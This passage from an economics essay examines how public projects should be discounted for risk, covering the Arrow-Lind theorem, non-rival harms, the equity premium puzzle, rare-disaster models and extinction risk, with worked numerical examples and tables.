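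These problems make the private margin a less reliable measure, but a premium is still needed. Lund's derivation does not assume that people can trade all their risks or have chosen their risky investments well. A taxpayer who has never owned a share is still worse off if a public project loses money in the year she loses her job.

The financial economist Deborah Lucas goes further and argues that market prices are usually the best measure available. In *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can't Teach Us About the Social Discount Rate*, Lucas (2023) argues that the government's ability to borrow cheaply does not make a project cheap. Lenders accept a low rate because taxpayers will cover any losses, through higher taxes or reduced services. She calls taxpayers "conscripted equity holders" because they bear shareholders' risks without having chosen to.

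Lucas also argues that critics of market prices still rely on one when they use the yield on government bonds. Investors pay extra for bonds that are easy to sell and useful as collateral, so the yield is an imperfect guide to how society values the future.

The main alternative is to calculate the premium from μ and the uncertainty of consumption, as in the dam example. Lucas objects that the answer depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. With a μ of 5, she gets a premium of 0.3% if consumption varies by 2.5%, which is typical of the whole economy, and 5% if it varies by 10%, which is typical of an individual. This range is less of a problem for public projects because much of an individual's variation comes from events such as illness or divorce, which have no connection with a dam or a power station. The higher figure would be appropriate only if people's personal misfortunes tended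 to coincide with the project's losses.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, prefers to convert uncertain benefits into certainty equivalents and discount them at a risk-free rate. It expects the adjustment usually to be too small to matter. This is true of the dam if the standard deviation of its benefit is £100 million, because the premium for its link with income is then £2 million, or 2% of the expected benefit. At the original standard deviation of £1 billion, the premium is 20%. The advice therefore suits routine projects with fairly predictable benefits, but not projects whose results could vary enormously.

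Norway has tried several of these approaches. According to Lund, the government made no adjustment for risk before 1997, following Arrow and Lind. A commission then recommended a premium for systematic risk, based partly on the capital asset pricing model, which ties an investment's premium to how its return moves with the whole market. In 2012 another commission judged that model a poor basis for public discount rates and advised against separate rates for different classes of risk. It still allowed a higher rate for projects with clearly high systematic risk, and a lower one for projects where that risk was clearly low or negative, such as employment programmes.

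Lund agrees with the 2012 commission about the model's weaknesses but would still use market evidence. When a public project displaces a private one, the return that private investors required is part of what society gives up. Market data can also provide a first estimate of a project's covariance with income.

That estimate may not last. Lund compares two studies of the covariance between oil prices and share indices. One used daily and weekly data and found a negative covariance for almost all of 1993–2008, while the other used monthly data and found a negative covariance in 2003–2008 but a positive one before and after. A likely reason is that the source of uncertainty changed. When demand drives the oil price, oil is expensive in booms, which justifies a positive premium, but when supply is disrupted, oil is expensive while the rest of the economy does badly, which justifies a negative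 one. An official who based a public oil project's premium on private returns in 2007 could have chosen the wrong sign for the financial crisis that followed.

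## Risks that cannot be divided among taxpayers, 1973–1984

Sandmo's objection applied to projects that yield the most when people are already rich. A project without that link to income can still need a risk premium if taxpayers cannot divide its risk among themselves.

Economists call a benefit rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with water from a reservoir. Clean air is non-rival, because everyone can breathe it at once. Arrow and Lind's taxpayers share a sum of money, which is rival, so each person's part of the risk shrinks as the population grows. But adding people to a city with polluted air does not reduce anyone's exposure.

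### Harms that everyone suffers in full

Anthony Fisher raised this problem in a short note, *Environmental Externalities and the Arrow-Lind Public Investment Theorem* (1973). An externality is an effect on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. If a public project may damage the environment, and everyone would suffer the damage in full, the government cannot divide the risk among taxpayers.

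A financial risk with variance V, shared equally by n taxpayers, has a total premium of about ½AV/n, where A is absolute risk aversion. If each person instead bears a separate, undivided risk with variance s², the premium is ½As² per person and

total premium ≈ n × ½As²

The 50 million taxpayers in the dam example each consume £25,000 and have a μ of 2, so A is 0.00008. If emissions from a public power station are equally likely to be harmless or to do £1,000 of harm to each person, the expected harm is £500 per person and the standard deviation is also £500. Each person would pay about £10 on top of the expected harm to remove the uncertainty, for a total of £500 million, compared with £0.8 million for the dam's risk.

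A large enough financial risk can carry the same premium as the pollution. A project with a standard deviation of £25 billion also exposes each of 50 million taxpayers to a typical gain or loss of £500, so its premium is also £500 million. If the population doubles, however, the premium on the financial project falls to £250 million, while the premium on the pollution rises to £1 billion. For a country of a given size, officials can therefore start by comparing the typical gain or loss per person with that person's consumption.

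In the pollution example the premium is only 2% of the expected harm, so an official who ignored it would make a small error. The error grows quickly with the size of the harm. If the possible damage were £10,000 per person, the premium would be about £1,250, a quarter of the £5,000 expected harm. The premium applies even if the pollution is no worse in years when incomes are low.

Foldes and Rees's short proof of the theorem helps show where it fails. The proof relies on each person's gain or loss becoming so small, as the population grows, that marginal utility hardly changes. This requires the gain or loss per person, multiplied by the population, to approach a finite figure. If a harm stays at £1,000 per person as the population grows, the total has no limit, and marginal utility still differs between the good and bad outcomes.

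### Projects that grow with the population

Foldes and Rees point out that some projects, such as an electricity grid, have to expand roughly in line with the population. Electricity is a rival good, but a country with twice as many people needs about twice as much grid, so each person's stake in it stays about the same.

The premium may also grow, depending on whether the parts of the grid fail together. Suppose every million people need a section of grid whose cost is typically £100 million above or below the estimate, and all taxpayers share the total. If the sections have unrelated problems, pooling offsets the growth of the grid and the total premium stays constant. If every section uses the same faulty transformer, each taxpayer faces a typical gain or loss of £100 however large the population, so the total premium rises with the number of taxpayers.

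| Risk | Total premium, 5 million people | 50 million people | 500 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dam, shared by all | £8 million | £0.8 million | £0.08 million |
| Grid with unrelated faults | £0.4 million | £0.4 million | £0.4 million |
| Grid with the same fault everywhere | £2 million | £20 million | £200 million |
| Pollution that may cost each person £1,000 | £50 million | £500 million | £5 billion |

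Many projects combine rival and non-rival benefits. Suppose the dam replaces a coal-fired power station and so also cleans the air. If it generates more electricity than expected, its financial return is higher and the air is cleaner. Suppose also that the value of the cleaner air to each person is typically £20 above or below its average, and moves exactly in step with the financial return. With 50 million people, each person's typical gain or loss is then £40, half from each risk, and the total premium is £3.2 million. The premium would be about £9.7 million in a country of 5 million, where each person has a larger share of the dam's financial risk, and also in a country of 500 million, where more people are exposed to the uncertainty about the air. Increasing the population lowers the premium only until the two risks are the same size for each person.

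The premium generally rises when more of a project's benefit is non-rival. Non-rival benefits also reach everyone in full, which makes people richer on average and so less averse to a gamble of a given size. This could stop the premium from rising, but the effect would have to be unusually strong. If each person's stake in a project doubles, the variance quadruples, while average consumption at most doubles. With a constant μ, absolute risk aversion therefore falls by no more than half, and the premium per person at least doubles.

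### Gains and losses that stay with a few people

Other risks could be divided among all taxpayers but remain with a small group because the government does not divide them. Foldes and Rees apply this objection to projects meant for a small part of the population and to side effects of national projects that unavoidably fall on particular people. If the state built the £100 million dam but all the gains and losses went to 50,000 farmers in the valley below, the premium would still be £800 million, as it was when the dam had 50,000 owners.

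Arrow and Lind's assumption that the government compensates all losses matters even when the expected loss is modest. Suppose a new reservoir is certain to give a town a benefit of £6,400 for every farmer downstream. Each farmer has an income of £20,000 and a μ of 2, and faces an even chance of losing £10,000. The expected loss is £5,000 per farmer, so the project's expected net benefit is £1,400 per farmer.

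A farmer would pay up to £6,667 to stop the project, but would accept £6,180 in advance to put up with it. The figures differ because the payment makes the farmer richer, which makes the same risk less painful. Magill relates these two ways of valuing a project to tests named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A project passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The town could pay each farmer £6,180 and keep £220, so the reservoir passes. A project passes Hicks's test if the people who would gain from cancelling it could not compensate those who would lose. The reservoir fails this test, because each farmer could pay the town its £6,400 and still be £267 better off than with the reservoir.

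If the government instead promises to pay £10,000 to each farmer who suffers the loss, the average cost is £5,000 per farmer. If the farmers' losses are unrelated, or the scheme is small compared with the country, taxpayers can share this cost for almost no risk premium. The reservoir is then worth close to £1,400 per farmer, but only if the government makes the payments. If it uses the £1,400 figure in its appraisal and later refuses compensation, each farmer is as badly off as if they had lost £6,667 for certain.

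### Taxes on the income a project creates

Ordinary taxation spreads some of a small group's risk without a special compensation scheme. Suppose the 50,000 farmers below the dam pay 30% tax on their gains and receive 30% of any losses back from the treasury. They then bear 70% of each gain or loss. The risk premium depends on the square of that share, so it falls from £800 million to £392 million. The other 30% is spread over 50 million taxpayers, for whom the risk costs less than £0.1 million in total. The tax roughly halves the cost of the risk, but the dam is still not worth building.

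The same tax can undermine independence, as it did for the builder whose tax saving was smallest in a bad year. Foldes and Rees trace the link with a formula, which applies to their irrigation project. Let Z be the project's total benefit, z the part that one person receives directly, T the tax rate on the benefit, and a that person's share of all private income in the country. If the government uses the revenue to cut income tax, the person's income changes by

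(1 − T)z + aTZ

The second term is the person's share of the tax cut. It depends on a, because people with higher incomes save more tax when the rate falls. A person's income without the project also depends on a, so the two move together even if the harvest on irrigated land is unrelated to anyone's wages.

Spending the revenue on public services, with tax rates unchanged, creates a similar connection. Each person's gain then depends on how much they benefit from an extra pound of public spending, which also affects how well off they were before the project. Here the connection may be helpful, because someone who loses earnings through illness also uses hospitals more, so a project that pays for hospitals benefits her most when her income is low.

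Foldes and Rees look for conditions that would restore independence when the government cuts taxes. One is that each person's share of national income is the same in every possible outcome, which would rule out ordinary misfortunes such as losing a job. Another is that the state takes nearly all income in tax, and a third is that private income per head falls towards zero as the population grows. They consider none of these an acceptable basis for real decisions, which leaves only projects that do not affect the public finances. That would exclude Britain's nationalised industries. They note that the returns of these industries counted for many purposes as a source of public finance, much like indirect taxes.

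Even when a project has no effect on taxes, the theorem applies only if the project's benefit to each person is independent of the gap between private income and public spending per head, of what that person gains from public spending, and of how their income compares with the average. Officials would have to check this for everyone to whom they applied the theorem. Foldes and Rees conclude that it applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances.

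They show that exact independence is unlikely but do not estimate how large the resulting premiums would be. For the builder, the tax connection reduced a £2 benefit by about 15 pence, or 7.5%. An error of that size would change the decision on a marginal project, but not on one whose benefits were twice its costs.

### What a risk-neutral government can and cannot absorb

A government is risk-neutral if it judges projects only by their expected benefits. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, a later reassessment, states the theorem for any large population of stakeholders, such as taxpayers. A company with millions of small shareholders may therefore come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than a state irrigation scheme that serves a single valley.

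Fesselmeyer, Mirman and Santugini question risk neutrality even for a risk that people can divide. In their model, taxpayers choose how much of a project's risk to take. If the project costs them its full expected benefit, they take none, since they would bear some risk and gain nothing on average. By the same reasoning, 50 million people would buy all the shares in the dam for a total of £98.4 million, but none at £100 million. The difference is small, and a government can compel people to pay taxes, so this objection matters little in practice for a single dam. With pollution, people cannot choose a smaller share of the risk at any price.

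Compensation works less well when everyone may suffer the same loss. To pay £1,000 to each of 50 million people, the government would need £50 billion, most of which it would have to take from the people it was compensating. It could borrow abroad or leave part of the bill to later taxpayers, but only if those lenders or taxpayers had escaped the damage. Tax receipts might also have fallen, and the higher tax rates needed to replace the lost revenue would discourage work.

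Many harms are partly individual and partly collective, and insurance can remove the individual part. Suppose a pollutant will cost each of its victims £10,000, and scientists think it equally likely to affect 2% or 10% of the population. Without insurance, each person has a 6% chance of the loss and would pay a premium of about £360 above the expected cost of £600 to avoid the risk. If everyone insures everyone else, each person pays £200 in the better case and £1,000 in the worse one, and the premium falls to about £6.60. Insurance removes the uncertainty about who will be ill, which accounted for most of the original premium, but not the uncertainty about how many will be. Across 50 million people, the remaining premium totals about £330 million.

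A loss from AI could involve several of these risks at once. If an AI-directed attack shut down electricity and payments across a country, the disruption would be non-rival, because one household's losses would not reduce its neighbours'. Taxpayers could divide the repair bill, though they would be poorer when they paid it. Additional harm to particular groups, such as hospital patients, would be concentrated unless the state could still compensate them.

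## How correlated risk came to be priced, 1978–2014

Sandmo's rule takes the premium for correlated risk from private companies, so it offers little help with projects that no company would undertake for profit, such as a flood barrier or a vaccine stockpile. In the 1970s financial economists developed a formula that calculates the premium from people's consumption instead, which Gollier credits to Mark Rubinstein (1976), Robert Lucas (1978) and Douglas Breeden (1979). Robert Lucas is a different economist from Deborah Lucas, who defends the use of market prices.

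The formula applies to any project, public or private. With ordinary economic fluctuations, it gives a premium so small that governments could almost ignore it, yet shareholders have earned a premium more than ten times as large. Economists trying to explain this gap began to consider rare disasters.

### A benefit is worth more when people are poor

Lucas pictured the economy as an orchard. *The long run discount rate controversy* (Gollier and Hammitt, 2014) describes a version in which the number of trees is fixed, people eat all the fruit, and nature determines how fast the harvest grows. People can sell each other claims to the fruit, but this does not protect them as a group from a bad harvest. The price of trees therefore has to settle at a level where people are willing to own all of them.

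Suppose someone gives up a small sum P today in return for an uncertain benefit B in t years. The sacrifice costs U′(C₀) × P in utility, where C₀ is consumption today. In each possible outcome the benefit adds U′(C_t) × B, which the discount for pure time preference, δ, then reduces. The cost and the average gain are equal when

P = E[e^(−δt) × U′(C_t) / U′(C₀) × B]

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and using it makes discounting continuous instead of yearly. The fraction compares the value of an extra pound in the future with its value now. When μ is 2, the fraction is 4 if consumption has halved by the time the benefit arrives and ¼ if it has doubled. A benefit of £100 is therefore worth sixteen times as much in the first case as in the second.

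### The risk-free rate and the premium

Let x be next year's growth in consumption, measured as the change in its natural logarithm, and suppose it follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ. For any number k, the average of e^(kx) is then e^(kg + ½k²σ²). With a constant μ, the fraction in the pricing formula equals e^(−μx), so a certain benefit of 1 due in a year is worth

E[e^(−δ − μx)] = e^(−δ − μg + ½μ²σ²)

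and the risk-free rate is

r_f = δ + μg − ½μ²σ²

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule. The third, the precautionary term, lowers the rate because people value a guaranteed benefit more when their future is uncertain. Suppose again that a person has an even chance of consuming 80 or 120. With a μ of 2, an extra unit is worth 1.56 times as much at 80 as at 100, and 0.69 times as much at 120. The average is 1.13, so uncertainty raises the value of a guaranteed unit by 13% even though average consumption is 100. Economists call this property of preferences "prudence." Gollier notes that it fits the observation that people save more when their future income becomes less certain.

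A risky project needs one more number, its consumption beta. If β is 2, the benefit typically rises by about 2% when consumption rises by 1%. As Lund showed, variation unrelated to consumption has no effect on the discount rate. Leaving it out, the expected benefit is

E[e^(βx)] = e^(βg + ½β²σ²)

and its present value is

E[e^(−δ + (β − μ)x)] = e^(−δ + (β − μ)g + ½(β − μ)²σ²)

The discount rate that turns the first figure into the second is

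r = r_f + βμσ²

The term βμσ² is the risk premium. It comes from the cross term in (β − μ)², which multiplies β, the project's exposure to consumption, by μ, people's aversion to risk. The premium is zero if β is zero and negative if β is negative.

With a μ of 2 and a σ of 2%, the precautionary term is ½ × 4 × 0.0004, or 0.08%, and so is the premium for a project with a beta of 1. The two cancel, so officials should discount such a project at the plain Ramsey rate, as if the future were certain. More generally, the adjustments cancel when β is half of μ. An official who adds the premium but omits the precautionary term will undervalue every project.

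The formula gives the same answer for the dam as the earlier calculation. The standard deviation of the dam's benefit was ten times its expected value, and its correlation with income was 0.5, so its beta is 0.5 × 10 / 0.02 = 250. Multiplying by 0.08% gives 20% of the expected benefit, or £20 million. A beta of 250 is extreme, but net benefits can easily have large betas. If a project has revenues of 110 and fixed costs of 100, a 1% fall in revenue cuts the net benefit by 11%.

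### Estimating beta and long-run uncertainty

Analysts can estimate a beta by comparing the past growth of an industry's output with that of the economy. Gollier cites American estimates for 1997–2018 of 2.27 for railways and −0.32 for hospitals. People travel and ship much less in a recession, but they still fall ill. These figures cover only two decades and measure each industry's income, which leaves out part of the social benefit, such as the value that patients place on recovering.

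The same estimates can lead to very different discount rates, depending on how uncertain long-run growth is. If each year's growth varies independently with a standard deviation of 3%, good and bad years largely offset each other over nine decades, and with a μ of 2 the premium per unit of beta is only 0.18%. But the average growth rate is also uncertain. Gollier uses a survey of 13 forecasters, whose combined forecast was that world income per person would grow by an average of 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. An error in that average affects every year in the same direction, so it does not cancel out. With the same μ, the risk-free rate falls to 2.4% and the premium per unit of beta rises to 1.8%.

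Over 90 years, the discount rate would then be 6.49% for railways and 1.82% for hospitals. An expected benefit of £100 million after 90 years would be worth about £0.3 million today from a railway and £19 million from a hospital. The result depends heavily on betas from a short period staying the same for much longer.

Uncertainty about the odds of a bad year has a similar effect. Gollier compares an economy known to have a 50% chance of shrinking each year with one where the chance is either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. The chance of a bad first year is 50% in both. The chance of two bad years in a row is 25% in the first economy and 41% in the second, because a bad first year makes it more likely that the true chance is 90%.

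### The equity premium puzzle

In 1985 Mehra and Prescott, in *The Equity Premium*, compared the theory with American data for 1889–1978. Over that period shares returned an average of 6.98% a year after inflation and short-term safe debt returned 0.80%, a difference, called the equity premium, of 6.18 percentage points. Annual consumption growth had a standard deviation of 3.6%. Mehra and Prescott found that the model could produce an equity premium of at most 0.35 percentage points with μ no higher than 10 and a safe return between 0 and 4%.

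Shares returned more than short-term government debt in all eleven countries for which Gollier and Hammitt reproduce figures from 1900 to 2006. The difference ranged from 3.1 percentage points in Denmark to 7.2 in Australia. Gollier puts the beta of a diversified portfolio of shares at around 3, so an equity premium of 6% implies a premium of about 2% per unit of beta.

A higher μ would raise the predicted premium, but only an absurdly high one would raise it enough. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, calculates that a 7% equity premium would require a μ of 175 if consumption varies by 2% a year. A person with that μ and a consumption of 100 would give up 9.6 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10.

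A higher μ also makes the predicted safe return less accurate. If people expect to be richer and strongly prefer a steady standard of living, they want to borrow against their future income, which drives up interest rates. With a μ of 4, Barro's model without disasters predicts a safe return of 12.7%, while actual returns have averaged below 2%. Economists call this second failure the risk-free rate puzzle.

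How a government responds to Arrow and Lind depends on which explanation is right. If the true premium is 0.08% per unit of beta, using the risk-free rate for a project with a beta of 1 overstates a benefit due in thirty years by only about 2%. Sandmo's correction would then be right in principle but would hardly matter. If the premium is 2%, the overstatement is about 80%.

### Rare disasters

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a small chance of a crash to Mehra and Prescott's model, in which the economy alternated between good and poor years of similar size. Rietz argued that shareholders also demand compensation for an unlikely collapse. If no collapse happens during the years economists study, shareholders collect the compensation without suffering the loss, and their returns look too high.

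In Rietz's model, a crash lasts a year and never happens twice in a row. Growth then returns to normal, but from a lower level, so after a crash that halves output, consumption takes 38 years of average growth to recover. Rietz looked for combinations of assumptions that would match the American returns, and the table gives one for each size of crash.

| Fall in output | Yearly probability | μ required | Safe return | Equity premium |
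|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.4% | 8.85 | 0.84% | 6.49% |
| A half | 0.3% | 5.3 | 0.89% | 6.15% |
| Almost everything | 0.01% | 1.59 | 0.86% | 6.17% |

A model that assumes larger crashes can explain the data with a lower crash probability and a more ordinary aversion to risk. Mehra and Prescott replied in *The equity risk premium* (1988) that they did not consider the puzzle resolved. Barro thought economists were sceptical mainly because they believed Rietz's crashes were larger and more frequent than those in the historical record.

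Barro therefore counted the falls of at least 15% in income per person in 35 countries during the twentieth century. He left out five that followed the world wars because they came mainly from cuts in military spending and had not made consumers poorer. That left 60 falls in 3,500 country-years, a probability of 1.7% a year. The average fall was 29%, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64%. American income fell by 31% in the Great Depression.

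The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of the 60 events, so the events are not independent and the estimate rests on very few global episodes. Barro notes that one could instead count three worldwide disasters in a century, or 3% a year, with a smaller average fall because about half the countries escaped a 15% decline each time.

Disasters add a second part to the premium. If p is the yearly probability and b is the fraction of consumption lost, the premium on a claim to total consumption is approximately

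μσ² + p × E[b × ((1 − b)^(−μ) − 1)]

The expression (1 − b)^(−μ) is marginal utility in the disaster divided by marginal utility in normal times. Each possible loss therefore counts in proportion to its size and to how much more a pound is worth when the loss happens. For a 1% chance of a 40% fall, with a μ of 2, the second part is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1.78, or 0.71%. The first part is still 0.08%.

Barro also assumed that inflation or default reduces the value of government debt in 40% of disasters. With a μ of 4, the premium rises from 0.16% without disasters to 3.6% with them, and the expected safe return falls from 12.7% to 3.5%. Corporate debt adds to shareholders' risk and raises the predicted equity premium to 5.4%. With a μ of 3, that premium is only 2.4%, so the explanation still requires strong risk aversion.

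The equity premium depends far more on how severe disasters are than on how often they happen. Barro calculated how often they would have to happen to produce a premium of 7% with a μ of 4. The probability would have to be 1% a year if each disaster halved income, but 13.9% if each cut it by a quarter. Adding 21 historical falls of between 10% and 14% changed the premium by only 0.03 percentage points. Equally large gains would not offset the disasters, because extra money is worth little to people who have suddenly become rich.

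The possibility of disaster lowers the risk-free rate by more than it raises the risk premium. In the example of a 40% fall, the risk-free rate drops by about 1.8 points, so a project with a beta of 1 has a lower discount rate than it would without the disaster risk. Freeman and Groom's deduction of half a point from the Ramsey rate follows the same reasoning. A government that adds a disaster premium to a risk-free rate that ignores disasters omits the larger of the two effects.

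The premium also stops being proportional to beta when disasters are possible. Gollier assumes a μ of 2 and ordinary variation of 3%. Adding a 1% yearly chance that consumption halves lowers the risk-free rate from 3.82% to 0.71%. Gollier reports the new premium as 2.45%, but in his formula that is the full discount rate for a beta of 1, so the premium is 1.74 percentage points. The table extends the calculation to other betas.

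| Beta | Premium without disasters | Premium with disasters | Premium if it were proportional to beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.18 | −3.23 | −1.74 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 3.27 | 5.22 |

An official who estimated the premium for a beta of 1 and multiplied it by each project's beta would penalise very cyclical projects too heavily and give projects that work as insurance only about half the reduction they deserve.

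### Doubts about the disaster explanation

Ghosh and Julliard (2012) asked *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* and answered "Probably not". They tested the theory with data from the United States and eight other rich countries, using a method that allows bad years to be more likely than their historical frequency suggests. The theory still fit the data only if investors were very averse to risk. Disasters of the sizes in the world record would have to occur every 6 to 10 years to explain the premium, whereas Barro's figure implies one every 59 years.

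Ghosh and Julliard trace much of the difference to timing. Barro treated the whole decline during a war or depression as a single sudden fall, though most declines took several years. This raises the premium because marginal utility rises faster and faster as consumption falls. With a μ of 4, a sudden fall of 29% adds about six times as much to the premium as four surprises of 8% that produce the same total decline.

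Barro had anticipated this objection, arguing that when a war begins, people learn that a long decline is likely, so the bad news comes at once even if the losses come gradually. He also recalculated the premium with periods of three and five years, adjusting the declines for the growth that countries would otherwise have had, and got 4.6% and 3.8%, close to the original 3.6%. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much people know at the start of a disaster, which income data cannot show.

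Ghosh and Julliard also have evidence that does not depend on this point. They found the mix of good and bad years that would best explain the premium with low risk aversion, then used it to simulate histories as long as the real one. Few of these histories produced a puzzle as large as the actual one, because most contained enough crashes to pull down the average return on shares. More frequent crashes also made it harder to explain why some kinds of shares earn more than others, since nearly all shares fall together in a crash. Ghosh and Julliard suspect that recessions are a better explanation than disasters. They also cite research finding that stock option prices imply much smaller disasters than Barro's.

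Recovery after a disaster also reduces the premium. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and colleagues, used consumption data for 24 countries over more than a century and found that countries later regained about half of what they had lost. The paper's model still produces a sizeable premium, but it is substantially smaller than in models where the loss is permanent.

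These criticisms make share prices a poor guide to how likely or severe investors think a disaster would be, because something else may explain most of the equity premium. They do much less to weaken the case for valuing benefits more highly in a disaster. A generator that works at the bottom of a depression is more valuable because people are poor then, whether they became poor in one year or four. Benefits that arrive after a partial recovery are worth less. If consumption falls by 40% and then regains half the loss, marginal utility drops from 2.8 times its normal level to 1.6 times.

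### What a payment in a disaster is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption next year will be 40% below normal, and μ is 2. Marginal utility in the disaster is 0.6^(−2), or 2.78 times normal. Its average over both outcomes is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.78 = 1.018

One claim pays 100 next year if the disaster happens and nothing otherwise. Another pays 100 only if the disaster does not happen. Their certainty equivalents are

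disaster claim: 0.01 × 100 × 2.78 / 1.018 ≈ 2.7

normal-times claim: 0.99 × 100 × 1 / 1.018 ≈ 97.3

The disaster claim has an expected value of 1 and is worth 2.7. The normal-times claim has an expected value of 99 and is worth 97.3. Someone who owns both receives 100 whatever happens, so what the two claims are worth adds up to 100.

Suppose a backup power network would cost £2 million next year whether or not the disaster happens, and would prevent £100 million of losses if it does. The expected benefit is £1 million, so a risk-neutral government would reject the network. The certainty equivalent of the benefit is £2.7 million, so the network is worth building if it is certain to work. If there is a 40% chance that the disaster would also disable the network, the benefit is worth only £1.6 million, which is less than the cost. The network must be at least 73% reliable in the disaster to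 be worth building, and its reliability in normal years does not affect this calculation.

The table shows how the value of the disaster claim changes with the size of the fall and with μ. The probability is always 1%, so the expected value is always 1. The smallest, average and largest falls in Barro's data were 15%, 29% and 64%.

| Fall in consumption | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
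| 15% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 29% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 64% | 2.7 | 7.2 | 37.6 |

The choice of μ makes only a modest difference for a 15% fall, but it changes the value of the claim by a factor of 14 for a 64% fall. Disagreements about risk aversion that hardly matter for an ordinary recession can therefore determine whether protection against a severe disaster is worthwhile. The calculation also needs a limit on how bad the disaster can be, because marginal utility grows without bound as consumption approaches zero.

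These values apply to small projects. A programme large enough to restore half of the lost consumption would leave people only 20% poorer than normal. The last pound it provided would be worth 1.6 times as much as in normal times, so multiplying the programme's entire benefit by 2.8 would overstate its value.

### Arrow and Lind as the case of zero beta

In 2014 Luc Baumstark and Christian Gollier used this theory to reassess the Arrow–Lind theorem in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*. They accept the theorem for benefits that are widely shared and independent of systematic risk, and so have a beta of zero in the pricing formula. They argue that governments wrongly applied this special case to risky public projects in general.

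The older positions then become different assumptions about beta. Hirshleifer and Sandmo expected a public power station to have roughly the same beta as a private one, usually positive. Arrow and Lind's dam has a beta of zero because its returns are independent of the rest of the economy. A project whose benefits are greatest when people are poor has a negative beta, so even the risk-free rate is too high a discount rate for it. Gollier's examples include military defence, intensive care units and earthquake-resistant buildings.

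Baumstark and Gollier also argue that low discount rates certainly helped the public sector expand in several Western countries over four decades. This historical claim is harder to establish than the theoretical one, because public spending also rose for many other reasons. A uniform risk-free rate would also have distorted the mix of projects, favouring railways over hospitals if Gollier's betas are roughly right.

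The sign of an asset's beta can depend on the kind of disaster. Barro found that short-term government debt gained an average of 7.5% a year in real terms during the Great Depression, while shares lost 15.3%, so an investor who looked only at that episode would have considered the debt excellent insurance. In the countries he examined for the Second World War, the same kind of debt lost an average of 18% a year, partly because of inflation, while shares lost 13.5%.

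## Extinction risk as a reason to discount, 2006–2025

An official who thinks humanity may end before a project pays off has a reason to discount its benefits, because there may be nobody left to enjoy them. This holds even if the official gives every generation equal weight.

Economists first applied this reasoning to individuals. In 1965 Menahem Yaari analysed how people should save when they do not know how long they will live. Someone who cares only about their own consumption adds the yearly risk of death to their discount rate. Yaari also found that annuities can cancel this effect. An annuity pays savers a higher return while they live, and the insurer keeps their money when they die. If the annuity is fairly priced, the extra return exactly offsets the risk of death. But that extra return comes from the money of savers who die early, so annuities cannot work if everyone dies at once.

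### Survival as a discount factor

Let M be the extinction hazard, the probability per year that humanity ends. A benefit due in t years finds someone alive to enjoy it with probability (1 − M)^t, so its expected value is

(1 − M)^t × B

For small M this nearly equals B / (1 + M)^t, so the hazard has the same effect as δ, the rate of pure time preference in the Ramsey rule.

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, gave the risk of extinction as its only reason for a positive δ. Nicholas Stern, who led the review, set δ at 0.1% a year, which implies that humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century. This rate reduces the value of a benefit due in thirty years by 3% and one due in a thousand years by 63%. The British Treasury's allowance for catastrophe is 1% a year, ten times as large.

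Suppose each year gives utility u for as long as humanity lasts, and extinction can happen only at the end of a year. Expected welfare is then

u + (1 − M)u + (1 − M)²u + … = u / M

With Stern's hazard this comes to 1,000u, and 1,000 years is also how long humanity would last on average.

The total is very sensitive to M. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. A hazard of 0.01% would give a total of 10,000u. Someone who finds this hazard and Stern's equally credible should expect 5,500u, the total for a hazard of about 0.018%. Averaging the two hazards gives 0.055%, which yields only about 1,800u, so officials who are unsure of the hazard should average the welfare totals instead.

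The formula also depends on the level of utility, unlike the Ramsey rule. Adding the same constant to every year's utility leaves the Ramsey rate unchanged, because the rule depends only on how quickly marginal utility falls. Adding the constant does change u/M, because u measures how much better it is for a year of human life to happen than not to happen. In *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, Mejean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) argue that the most relevant trade-off in climate policy may be between consumption now and the existence of future generations. They compare policies using welfare measures that differ in how much they value additional people.

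### Deaths that births can replace

The hazard of extinction and the risk of one's own death affect a selfish person in the same way, but they affect a family differently. Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out the difference in *The Paradox of Doom*, using a model where each person has the same yearly risk of death, m, at any age, and humanity as a whole faces the extinction hazard M.

A selfish person will be alive next year with probability (1 − m)(1 − M), so she discounts at roughly m + M. The head of a dynasty values the consumption of all its members, present and future. If births exactly replace deaths, the dynasty stays the same size until humanity ends, and its head discounts at M alone.

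Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene", for which a child only partly replaces a parent because the child carries only about half of the parent's genes. The table assumes that m is 1.25% (an average life of 80 years), that M is 0.1%, and that births offset half of the individual risk for a genetic lineage.

| Point of view | Discount rate | Value today of 100 units of utility in 50 years |
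|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 1.35% | 51 |
| Genetic lineage | 0.73% | 69 |
| Dynasty of constant size | 0.10% | 95 |

If the head of a growing dynasty adds up everyone's utility, the discount rate is even lower. If the dynasty grows by 0.5% a year, the rate would be about −0.4%, and total welfare would be infinite. If the head cares about average utility instead, the rate stays at M however fast the dynasty grows.

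People discount for extinction risk because they do not know when extinction will happen. Growiec and Prettner show that if people knew the date, selfish individuals would discount at m until then, whatever the date was.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from these results that people who accept that extinction is more likely than they thought become less patient, and so less willing to invest in anything with distant benefits, including preventing extinction. This is the paradox in their title, and they suggest that it helps explain why societies spend so little on pandemics, climate change and the dangers of advanced AI.

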